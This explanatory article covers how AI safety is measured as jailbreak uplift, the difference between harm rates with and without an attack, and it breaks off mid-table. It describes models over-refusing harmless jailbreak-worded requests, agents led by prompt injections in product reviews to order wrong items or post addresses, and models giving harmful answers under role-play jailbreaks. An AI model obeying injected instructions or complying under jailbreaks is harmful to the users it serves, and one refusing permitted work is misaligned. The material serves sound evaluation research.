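# Jailbreak Uplift: Measuring Safety as the Difference Between Adversarial and Benign Harm Rates

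## Harm rates, jailbreaks and baselines

Jailbreak uplift is the rise in an AI system's rate of harmful answers when someone deliberately tries to get past its safeguards. A tester measures the rate with and without the attack and subtracts the second from the first. The systems are mostly chatbots and other products built on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. The attacks are usually prompts too. Researchers more often give a simpler figure as their main result, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and found that 66 reported an ASR. An ASR alone doesn't show how often the system gives harmful answers when nobody attacks it, and that rate can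 considerably change how the ASR should be interpreted.

### From a prompt to a rate

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a system from giving help it should not give. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for attacks and defences, sorts safeguards by where they sit. Some are inside the model, which developers train to refuse harmful requests or give instructions to read before every conversation. Others surround the model, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Products often combine the two, because a filter alone can miss a harmful answer written in code or otherwise disguised.

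A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around these measures and obtain an answer the system would normally refuse. Researchers usually make one by taking a harmful request in plain words and altering it, for instance by setting it inside a role-play, encoding it, or adding persuasive argument. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the original request the seed prompt. It also separates the hazard (what kind of harm the answer could do) from the attack (how the prompt tries to obtain the answer), so that a tester can try every attack on every hazard. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′. The definition includes the special case where P is left unchanged. Sending the seed prompt unchanged is called a direct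 request.

Suppose a seed prompt asks for a fake news story. The tester sends it to the system unchanged and saves the response. Then the tester applies a jailbreak to the same seed prompt, sends the result in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and saves that response too. A judge, either a person or a program, labels each response harmful or harmless. If the jailbreak disguised the request, the judge also needs to see the seed prompt, because otherwise it may be hard to tell what the response is answering.

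It can be hard to label a response as harmful or harmless. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, responded to a fake-news request under attack by writing an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two automated judges flagged the story for violence, while two others classified it as parody and didn't flag it. The same response may therefore count as harmful or not depending on the judge, and a reader who sees only the final harm rate can't tell how it was counted.

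Of the 76 papers in that review, 39 judged responses with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe, and 35 asked a language model to judge them. Another 14 searched the responses for stock phrases of refusal, and 13 relied on people. Many papers combined methods. Each method also requires a decision about what should count. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the program it wrote contains errors. They chose this rule to measure the strength of the safeguards separately from the skill of the model, so that a model that attempts everything doesn't look safe merely because its attempts fail.

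### The definitions

Once every response has a label, the rest is arithmetic. A harm rate, H, is the share of a system's responses, in a stated set of conversations, that the judge labels harmful. The ASR is the harm rate when the prompts carry a jailbreak. The baseline is the condition whose harm rate the tester subtracts, and jailbreak uplift, U, is the difference:

U = H(attack) − H(baseline)

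Suppose a system gives 4 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests asked directly, and 22 when a jailbreak is applied to each request. The baseline harm rate is 4%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 22%, and the uplift over direct requests is 18 percentage points. The baseline needs to be named because there are other candidates, such as the harm rate in ordinary, innocent conversations. With any baseline, the subtraction isolates the effect of the attack only if the system, its settings and the judge are the same in both conditions.

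The 18 points are a net figure, so the jailbreak may have turned more than 18 refusals into harmful answers. If the 4 requests that succeeded when asked plainly also succeeded under attack, then exactly 18 refusals became harmful answers. But a jailbreak can also cause a request to fail that would have worked without it, perhaps because the system recognises the jailbreak or can't make sense of the disguised text. If that happened to all 4, then 22 refusals became harmful answers and 4 requests stopped working, which gives the same uplift of 18 points.

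A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rate that goes from 4% to 22% has risen by 18 percentage points. It has also risen by 450%, because 18 is 4.5 times the starting value of 4. Both figures are correct, so someone who wants to alarm or reassure readers can choose which one to report.

Even specialists can write "percent" when they mean "percentage points". Maple and colleagues measured a harm rate of 11.08% on direct requests and 18.65% under attack across eight systems. Their results section gives the gap as 7.57 percentage points, but their summary gives it as "7.57%". A reader who took that as a relative increase would put the harm rate under attack at about 11.9%. The actual relative increase is 68%.

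Papers also differ in what they count when they report ASR. The definition above counts responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes another common version, which counts a request as a success if any one of several attempts at it draws a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester can raise this rate just by making more attempts, without improving the attack. Two papers that both report an ASR of 40% may therefore have measured different things.

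### Where the two habits came from

The attack success rate is older than jailbreaks. It comes from research on altered pictures that fool image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "dog". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defined these adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Goodfellow stressed the word "designed". If an input had to fool the model to count as an adversarial example, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and measuring it would be uninformative. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) already uses "success rate" for the percentage of altered images that a classifier puts in a wrong category.

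*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling systems that recognise objects in radar images, traces the term "attack success rate" (ASR) from "error rate" in 2015 through "fooling rate" in 2017. Its definition counts only images that the classifier gets right when there is no attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) applies the same restriction, to separate the effect of the attack from the mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. An ASR defined this way has a baseline built in, so there is no need to subtract ordinary errors afterwards.

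Jailbreak researchers adopted the name but mostly dropped the restriction. In HarmBench, the ASR is the percentage of all test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour, including any that would have done so without a jailbreak. In the example of 100 requests, the image researchers' rule would exclude the 4 that succeeded when asked plainly and divide by the remaining 96. The result would be between 18/96 and 22/96, or roughly 19% to 23%, depending on how many of those 4 requests no longer succeeded with the jailbreak. This figure differs from the uplift of 18 points and would match the ASR of 22% only by coincidence.

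One argument for dropping the restriction is that language models fail differently from image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that whether a classifier has failed depends on the input. If an attack replaces the cat in a picture with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct, so the attack has shown nothing of interest. A language model, however, should never produce harmful text, whatever the input. On that view, a harmful answer is equally bad whether or not the user needed a jailbreak to get it, and subtracting a baseline would hide part of the problem. This seems right for measuring the safety of the system. It is a much weaker defence of ASR as a measure of the attack, because an attack should not be credited with answers the model would have given without it.

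Rando and colleagues also explain that an attack's success is harder to measure on language models than on image classifiers. It is easy to check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat, but harmful text has no formal definition. Early jailbreak studies relied on searching for particular strings of words, and researchers later turned to language models as judges. The field nevertheless kept the metric it had used for classifiers, even though deciding whether an attack has succeeded now requires judgement.

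Over the same period, researchers also began measuring systems without an attack. In 2024, HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) compared 18 attack methods, including one called Direct Request, which sent the description of the harmful behaviour as the prompt, with no disguise. This tested how well models could refuse when the harmful intent was obvious. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, direct requests succeeded 0.8% of the time. The most effective attack on that model, an automated search for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded 32.5% of the time. HarmBench lists the two rates in the same table row, as results of two methods, but does not report the difference between them, an uplift of 31.7 percentage points.

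Other researchers have also reported harm rates without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues list "base prompts" beneath eight attacks, and one of their judges labelled 24% of these requests successful on Vicuna, another open model. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many jailbreak studies report a similar figure, usually as a "baseline ASR". They used it to check the seed prompts, which was not its original purpose. In one large evaluation the baseline ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, but the supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request is not a safety failure, so a baseline that is high because of such requests indicates a problem with the test rather than the model.

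MLCommons, an organisation that runs shared benchmarks for AI systems, then made the comparison itself the result, in a measure called the Resilience Gap. Maple and colleagues define it as the safe-response rate on direct requests minus the safe-response rate under attack. This is jailbreak uplift calculated from safe responses instead of harmful ones.

### A second meaning of uplift

In AI safety, "uplift" also has an older, separate meaning. Human uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as a search engine or a textbook. Researchers measure it in trials that test what participants can do after reading a model's answers, whereas jailbreak uplift depends on how often those answers are harmful.

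HarmBench searched Google for answers to 20 requests chosen at random from AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, and found answers to half of them. A jailbreak that extracts those answers from a chatbot still adds to jailbreak uplift, though the attacker may have gained little beyond what a few minutes of searching would have given.

### Which number comes first

One of the attacks tested in HarmBench was a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people and collected online. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the templates succeeded 0.8% of the time, the same as direct requests. On SOLAR 10.7B, another model from 2023, they succeeded 61.2% of the time, against 61.3% for direct requests. The uplift is about zero for both models, so reporting uplift alone would make them look equally safe, although SOLAR complied with about three in five harmful requests. Reporting only the attack success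 rate (ASR) would show that difference, but it would also make the templates look effective against SOLAR, when they worked no better than direct requests.

A developer who publishes a safety report has to decide which of these figures to put at the top and what else readers need in order to tell a weak system from a strong attack.

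## The choice of baseline

Anyone who reports an uplift has to choose a baseline to subtract. The baseline is usually called "benign", which can mean ordinary users making harmless requests or direct requests for something harmful. For an agent, a system that carries out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, it can mean the same task with no attacker present. A tester could also subtract what the attacker can already do with other tools, such as a search engine. Two testers who choose different baselines can correctly report different uplifts for the same system under the same attack.

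### Intent and wording

Harmless requests and direct harmful requests are easy to confuse as baselines because neither contains a jailbreak. They differ in intent, which here means what the request asks for, since a tester usually can't know what the requester wants. A jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not its intent. A request can therefore be harmless or harmful, and direct or jailbroken, which gives four combinations. The table shows harm rates for three of them in an imaginary system, using the 4% and 22% from the earlier example of 100 requests.

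| Intent | Plain wording | Jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.1% | not yet measured |
| Harmful | 4% | 22% |

A developer who compares attackers with ordinary users would report a difference of 21.9 percentage points. That comparison changes the intent and the wording at once. Subtracting the direct-request rate and adding it back separates the two:

H(harmful, jailbreak) − H(harmless, plain) = [H(harmful, plain) − H(harmless, plain)] + [H(harmful, jailbreak) − H(harmful, plain)]

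The first bracket is the intent effect and the second is the technique effect. With the rates in the table, 21.9 = 3.9 + 18. The 18 points are the uplift over direct requests. The other 3.9 points require no skill from the attacker, because they come from direct harmful requests that the model sometimes complies with.

A second system might have rates of 0.1%, 20% and 22% in the same cells. Its total is also 21.9 points, but 19.9 are an intent effect and only 2 come from the jailbreak. The first developer needs better defences against disguised requests, while the second has a model that often complies with plainly worded harmful requests. Working only on jailbreaks would leave most of the second system's problem in place.

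Subtracting the harm rate for ordinary users may also change very little. Here it turns an attack success rate (ASR) of 22% into an uplift of 21.9 points, which adds almost no information about the jailbreak. Uplift is still a fair summary of how much worse the system behaves with attackers than with everyone else, as long as the harmless requests resemble what its users ask.

The split also depends on the order in which the two changes are made. Suppose the missing cell, harmless requests with jailbreak wording, has a harm rate of 0.5%. Adding the jailbreak wording first then raises the rate by 0.4 points, and adding harmful intent raises it by another 21.5, for the same total of 21.9. The 18 points are therefore the effect of the jailbreak on harmful requests, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on other requests.

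The comparison doesn't work if requests are misclassified. In the large evaluation whose "harmful" prompts included one about dating apps, direct requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that one clearly called for an answer that would break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Misclassified prompts like these leave less room for a jailbreak to raise the success rate. With a baseline of 94%, the uplift can't exceed 6 percentage points.

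### A harmless request that looks like a jailbreak

The remaining cell holds harmless requests in jailbreak wording, for example an elaborate role-play that ends by asking for a soup recipe. The refusal rate is more informative here than the harm rate, because a harmless request gives the system little opportunity to do harm. A system that refuses the soup recipe is probably reacting to the jailbreak wording, and its refusals of real jailbreaks may have the same cause.

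*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced a set of 262,000 training examples that covers all four cells. The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different parts of it, along with general instruction data, and tested each version on all four kinds of request.

| Cells in the safety training | Harmless, plain: refused | Harmful, plain: harm rate | Harmful, jailbreak: harm rate | Harmless, jailbreak: refused |
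|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.8% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful cells | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 7.2% | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Both plain cells | 6.4% | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |

The version trained only on harmful jailbreaks gave harmful answers to 1.0% of jailbreaks and 32.1% of direct requests, so its uplift would be about −31 points. This figure is rough because the plain and jailbreak prompts came from different test sets. Both uplift and ASR make this version look very resistant to jailbreaks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in jailbreak wording, and jailbreak templates from another collection succeeded 44.3% of the time. It seems to have learned to recognize the wording of its training jailbreaks much more than the harm in them. The version trained on all four cells refused only 1.6% of the harmless requests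 in jailbreak wording, and the unfamiliar templates succeeded 14.0% of the time.

Newer models can fail in the same way. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on the jailbreaks that most often worked against it. The ASR on one test set fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of harmless requests in jailbreak wording (lookalikes) rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. A control version trained on the same number of plain harmless prompts refused 32.4% and 4.7% respectively, so further training alone explains little of the increase. Adding lookalikes to the jailbreak training data lowered their refusal rate to 49.0% but raised the ASR to 5.1%. A developer who looked only at harm rates would have preferred the version trained without lookalikes, even though it refused far more of them.

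Comparisons between cells are cleanest when the requests match. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested format, and presented both with and without a role-play wrapper. Across four models, average refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the wrappers and from 0% to 10.4% with them. For three of the models, however, only the plain prompts came with a standard system message (a general instruction placed before the conversation), so the drop in those models' refusal rates combines the effect of the role-play with the effect of removing the message. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the message policy constant in a separate experiment. They also found that one of the hundreds of handwritten counterparts meant to be harmless was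 still harmful.

### Subtracting direct requests

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, call the uplift over direct requests "ASR Gain". They tested seven models on eight themes in medical ethics, including organ trading and bribery. For the baseline, they asked the models direct questions on each theme. For the attack, they used three role-play scenarios per theme, each at least two turns long, which gave 168 conversations. Of these, 138 drew a harmful response, an ASR of 82.1%. They describe the baseline as approaching 0% and the gain as more than 80 points, so the baseline must have been below about 2%.

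This design included no harmless requests, so the gain contains no intent effect. It does combine the effects of the role-play and the longer conversation, because the baseline questions were direct and single-turn. Asking plainly and then persisting might have produced part of the 80 points without the role-play. Chouldechova and colleagues make the related point that sending the same plain request many times is a much stronger baseline than sending it once. An attack that uses extra turns or attempts needs a baseline with the same number of each.

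With a baseline this low, the models also rank almost the same by gain as by ASR, from 38% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 100% for four others. The direct questions were still worth asking, because without them a reader couldn't rule out that the models would have given the same advice to anyone who asked, as SOLAR often did in HarmBench.

### When the user is not the attacker

Agents need a different baseline because the user may be innocent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark set in an online shop. In its main tests, a user asks an agent to buy something, and a product review contains instructions to do something else, such as order a different item or post the user's address publicly. The user's request is harmless and plain throughout, so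 the two-by-two table has no cell for the attack. The natural baseline is the same task in a shop with no injected instructions.

That comparison matters because agents also get lost or run out of time without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested two agents with two language models each, and recorded whether the attack achieved its goal, whether the user's task went wrong, and whether the agent behaved erratically, for instance by looping. They then ran 60 cases three times each in the unmodified shop, giving 180 runs for each pairing of agent and model. The user's task went wrong more often under attack in all four pairings, by 16.11 to 27.22 percentage points. Erratic behaviour rose by 1.11 to 15.00 points. The smallest increase is 2 runs out of 180, which is weak evidence that the attack made that pairing more erratic.

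Wang and colleagues conclude from these differences that the attacks caused most of the failures in their main tests. The differences support an effect on the user's task, but "most" is harder to establish because the table omits the failure rates behind them. Readers can't work out those rates from the main results either, because those results cover more kinds of attack. For example, when the agent BrowserUse ran with GPT-5, the task went wrong in 19.23% of the main runs. Subtracting the reported difference of 20.56 points would give a negative failure rate without an attacker.

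Wang and colleagues used the clean runs to check the two measures of disruption and did not report a difference for attack success itself. For many goals that may not matter, since an agent will rarely post a customer's address in a review unprompted. Other goals can be met without an attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long documents and also reported results without an attack. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised emails, the attacker's goal was to get a particular link into the summary, which never happened without an attack. In code review, the goal was to have the model approve a change to a program, and it approved 13% of changes with no injection. One simple attack reached its goal in 29% of code reviews and 21% of email summaries. Subtracting the no-attack rates leaves 16 percentage points for code review and 21 for email, so the attack had a larger effect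 on email summaries despite its lower raw success rate there.

### A negative difference

An extreme choice of baseline comes from biometrics, the use of bodily measurements to identify people. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) studied systems that recognise users by recordings of their brain activity. An attacker alters someone's recording to try to pass as another user, and the false acceptance rate is the share of such attempts that the system lets through. The baseline, which they call zero-effort, is the false acceptance rate for unaltered recordings. Attacker lift is the rate for altered recordings minus this baseline.

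| Activity during the recording | False acceptance under attack | False acceptance without alteration | Attacker lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting (four sets of recordings) | 76.0% to 85.7% | 81.2% to 89.6% | −5.4 to −3.4 points |
| Watching rapid images (two sets) | 13.5% and 16.2% | 10.3% and 11.1% | +3.2 and +5.1 points |

The resting recordings had by far the highest false acceptance rates under attack, although the attack slightly lowered those rates. Tapal and Bagley conclude that identification from resting recordings fails even without an adversary. Their attacker had to change every recording, whereas a real attacker would submit a recording unchanged if the system would already accept it. The lift was negative because changing such a recording could make the system reject it.

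The same applies to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak has a negative uplift over direct requests, it is a bad jailbreak, and an attacker would do better to ask directly. If the tester counts the direct request as one of the available attacks and reports whichever has the highest harm rate, the uplift can't fall below zero. Either way, as with SOLAR, a low uplift doesn't mean that the system is safe.

### Matching the baseline to the question

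The right baseline depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Baseline to subtract |
|---|---|
| How much more harm does the system produce for attackers than for ordinary users? | Harmless requests in plain wording |
| How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker would get by asking? | The same harmful requests, asked directly |
| How much of an agent's misbehaviour comes from the attacker? | The same task with no attacker present |
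| How much can an attacker do with the system that they couldn't do without it? | The attacker's other tools |

The question about other tools differs from the rest because answering it requires a trial of human uplift rather than a harm rate.

A report has to name its baseline next to the difference. MLCommons' Resilience Gap does this by definition, because its baseline is always direct requests. "An uplift of 18 points over direct requests" and "an uplift of 21.9 points over ordinary use" can describe the same test of the same system, but a reader who sees only "18 points" and "21.9 points over benign" would probably conclude that one system was safer than the other.

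## Absolute rates, differences and ratios compared

A dangerous system can have a small uplift, even with a well-chosen baseline. Suppose a tester measures two models, A and B, in ordinary use (harmless requests in plain wording) and then under attack. Model A's rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 12%, and model B's rises from 30% to 35%. A 30% rate in ordinary use would be unusually bad, but the large number makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

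| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in ordinary use (baseline) | 2% | 30% |
| Harm rate under attack (ASR) | 12% | 35% |
| Difference (uplift) | 10 points | 5 points |
| Risk ratio | 6 | 1.17 |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 1.3 |

A gives fewer harmful answers than B in both conditions, so it is the safer choice whether attackers are rare or common. A ranking by difference, risk ratio or odds ratio would still put B first, because all three measure how much the attack changes a model's harm rate, not how high that rate was without the attack.

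### Differences and ratios

A difference in harm rates converts directly into a count, so 10 percentage points means 10 more harmful answers in every 100 conversations when attackers replace ordinary users. The risk ratio, the harm rate under attack divided by the baseline rate, can't be converted into a count unless the reader also knows the baseline. A ratio of 6 could describe a rise from 2% to 12% or from 0.01% to 0.06%, which is only 5 more harmful answers in 10,000.

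When harmful answers are normally rare, the ratio shows that a safeguard has failed more clearly than the difference does. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both differences of 1 percentage point, but the model that started at 0.1% now gives harmful answers eleven times as often. If the baseline is direct requests, the ratio also shows how much a jailbreak reduces the number of tries an attacker can expect to need. As long as the tries are independent, someone who needs one harmful answer can expect to make 50 tries at a success rate of 2% and about 8 at 12%, so a risk ratio of 6 cuts the expected number of tries to a sixth.

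Low baselines also make the ratio unstable. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 plainly worded harmful requests to each of four models, tried each request ten times, and counted it as answered if any try worked. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one request and Claude Fable 5 answered none. If a jailbreak worked on 72 of the 360 requests (20%), the risk ratio would be 72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and undefined for Claude Fable 5, because its baseline is zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol had answered one more plain request, its ratio would fall to 36, while the difference would shrink by only 0.3 percentage points.

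Another weakness of the risk ratio is that it depends on whether the tester counts harmful answers or safe ones. The attack multiplies A's rate of harmful answers by 6 and B's by 1.17, so A looks far more affected. But A's rate of safe answers falls from 98% to 88% and B's from 70% to 65%, which gives almost the same ratio for both, 0.90 and 0.93. The difference is the same size either way, since 10 more harmful answers in 100 are also 10 fewer safe ones.

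The odds ratio avoids it too. Odds are the number of harmful answers for each harmless one, so A's odds rise from 2/98 to 12/88, and dividing the new odds by the old gives 6.7. If the tester counts safe answers instead, the result is 1 divided by 6.7. An odds ratio also has no upper limit, whereas a risk ratio can't exceed 3.3 when the baseline rate is 30%, because no rate can exceed 100%.

Because of these properties, whether an attack is "equally strong" against two models depends on the definition of strength, which can't be chosen by arithmetic alone. For the attack to affect B as strongly as A, B's harm rate would have to reach 40% if strength means the difference, 74% if it means the odds ratio, and an impossible 180% if it means the risk ratio.

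The odds ratio is easy to misread, because people tend to take "6.7 times the odds" to mean "6.7 times as likely". That is nearly true for A, where harmful answers are rare in both conditions, but badly wrong at higher rates. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine but the rate by only 1.8. In a safety report for general readers, the difference is probably the best of the three measures, provided both rates are shown next to it.

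### From rates to harmful answers

To turn rates into an expected number of harmful answers, one also needs to know how many conversations there are and how many of them come from attackers. Let N be the number of conversations and q the share that come from attackers. Attackers hold Nq conversations and get harmful answers at the rate H(attack). Everyone else holds N(1 − q) conversations and gets them at the rate H(benign), which here means the harm rate in ordinary use. The expected total is:

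N[(1 − q)H(benign) + qH(attack)]

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain q gives the same total in another form:

N × H(benign) + Nq × U

N × H(benign) is the number of harmful answers a model would give if every attacker behaved like an ordinary user. Nq × U is the number of additional harmful answers due to attacks. The two imaginary models compare as follows over a million conversations, 1% of which come from attackers.

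| Expected harmful answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| To ordinary users | 19,800 | 297,000 |
| To attackers | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| Total | 21,000 | 300,500 |
| Excess due to attack | 1,000 | 500 |

B gives about 14 times as many harmful answers as A, although its excess is half as large. A defence that removed the whole excess would cut A's harmful answers by about 5% and B's by 0.2%. B's developer would prevent many more harmful answers by working on ordinary conversations than on jailbreaks.

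A simple count treats all harmful answers alike, though helping an attacker with a weapon can do more harm than insulting an ordinary user. If each harmful answer to an attacker counts as much as 100 to ordinary users, the weighted totals are 139,800 for A and 647,000 for B. A is still the safer model, as it would be with any weight, because its rate is lower in both conditions. But the weighting changes what A's developer should work on, since harmful answers to attackers now make up 86% of A's total instead of 6%.

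Models with a very low baseline behave differently from A and B. The hypothetical system in the earlier table of intent and wording had a harm rate of 0.1% in ordinary use and 22% under attack. Over the same million conversations, it would give 3,190 harmful answers, with an excess over ordinary use of 2,190. Most of the harm in this case comes from attacks, so the excess is a reasonable guide to the total. If the baseline were instead the 4% harm rate for direct requests, the excess would be 1,800.

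Even a tiny harm rate can produce a large count of harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A harm rate of 0.001% would go unnoticed in 99 out of 100 tests with 1,000 queries, but with a billion queries a day it would produce 10,000 harmful answers daily. The hardest number to obtain is q, because developers can't easily tell who is an attacker, and testers who simulate users have to choose a value for it.

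### When the difference is informative

Two other hypothetical models, C and D, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. On direct requests, C has a harm rate of 18% and D has a harm rate of 1%. They would look equal in a table of ASRs, but C's uplift over direct requests is 2 percentage points and D's is 19.

The uplift limits how far a defence against jailbreaks can lower a model's harm rate under attack. A defence that made disguised requests no more successful than plain ones would lower that rate from 20% to 1% for D, but only from 20% to 18% for C. C therefore mainly needs better handling of direct requests, while D needs better resistance to jailbreaks.

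The two models also differ in who can misuse them. An attacker needs no skill to get harmful answers from C. If one attacker in ten uses a jailbreak and the rest ask plainly, C gives harmful answers to 18.2% of attackers' requests and D to 2.9%, a sixfold difference despite their equal ASRs.

Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic harm could reply that one skilled attacker is enough to cause it, and that unskilled attackers can use a jailbreak as soon as somebody publishes it. This is a good reason to report the ASR. The baseline is still useful, because a developer who knows only that the ASR is 20% can't tell what to fix.

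MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* proposes that organisations measure the Resilience Gap as a regular part of running a system.

### Limited room, worse baselines and blanket refusal

Part of B's small uplift comes from a ceiling effect. An attack can only add harm by turning safe answers into harmful ones, and B gave fewer safe answers at baseline. One correction is to divide the uplift by the share of answers that were safe at baseline, which gives 10/98, or 10.2%, for A and 5/70, or 7.1%, for B. If the attack had turned 10.2% of B's safe answers into harmful ones, B's uplift would have been 7.1 points. The ceiling effect therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 5 points between the two uplifts, and the remaining 2 or so arise because the attack works less well on B. The corrected figure still ranks B ahead of A because, like the uplift, it leaves out the 30% of B's answers that were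 harmful at baseline.

A developer could also reduce the uplift by raising the baseline harm rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of direct requests and 12% of jailbroken ones. If the developer relaxed the model's refusals until it answered 10% of direct requests harmfully, and the ASR stayed at 12%, the uplift would fall from 10 points to 2. The model would look more resistant to jailbreaks even though it had become more dangerous. The risk ratio is even easier to manipulate, because raising the baseline from 2% to 4% halves it.

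This can happen without any intent to deceive. The baseline also rises when a test set has many requests that the model is right to answer, such as the one about dating apps, or when a judge labels too many harmless answers harmful. The remedy is to publish both rates, so that a reader who sees "10% to 12%" where the previous version had "2% to 12%" will notice that the harm rate under attack has not improved.

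Publishing both rates doesn't show whether a system refuses too much. A system that refuses everything has a harm rate of 0% with and without an attack, so its ASR and uplift are both perfect even though it is useless. Some WildTeaming models refused more than half of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. A report therefore also needs the wrongful refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system declines.

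People who compare systems often want one figure rather than three. If one has to come first, the ASR is the safer choice. Uplift is the ASR minus the benign harm rate, which can't be negative, so uplift can't exceed the ASR. A low ASR therefore guarantees a low uplift, but a system with a low uplift can still have an ASR of 35%, as B does, or higher.

### What public trackers report

Three public trackers currently compare the safeguards of many models, and all of them use absolute measures as their main figures.

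Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that lowers a model's score for wrongful refusals. It tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis explains that without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

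The penalty for blanket refusal in such a score depends on the weights and the type of mean. If refusals carry two-thirds of the weight, a system that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100 with an ordinary average. It would score 0 with a harmonic mean, because a single very low value pulls that mean down sharply.

The Artificial Analysis index covered 56 models at launch and combines five evaluations, including AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models keep refusing under common attack techniques. The index merges this result with the others, so two models could have the same score and very different uplifts. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services, but runs freely downloadable models without added safety filters. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but a gap between an open and a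 closed model may come from the filters.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has separate benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons, each covering 54 models. The main figure is the chance that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards in one attempt. This is an ASR, with no baseline subtracted. The newest results for these benchmarks are from November 2026.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical | Biological |
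|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The missing baseline makes little difference at these rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's uplift on chemical weapons can't be more than 1.4 points on this benchmark, however it responds to direct requests. But the choice between differences and ratios still matters when comparing models. On chemical weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's adversarial harm rate is 4.3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or four times as high. On biological weapons, it is 3.3 points higher, or about twice as high.

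Allowing only one attempt also makes the safeguards look stronger than they would be against someone persistent. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. According to its figures, only 2.8% of attempts succeeded (157,308 of 5.7 million), but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

If testers keep trying until they succeed, the ASR can stop being useful. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about jailbreaks that work across many requests, reported that testers had broken every system they examined. When every system has an ASR of 100% and baselines are similar, neither the ASR nor its difference from the baseline can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. The effort needed to break a system can still distinguish them. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours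 within six months.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures effort in dollars. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), argues that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which can show improvement but not whether the model is secure. It also argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Such an attacker looks for the model that is easiest to break and has no reason to care how far that model's harm rate rose from a baseline.

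Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from a collection of 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They tried them on four leading models in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. They ran those that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75%. The results describe the models as they were in the week of 13 July 2026.

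| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Cost to find one at random | Direct requests answered in ten tries (of 360) |
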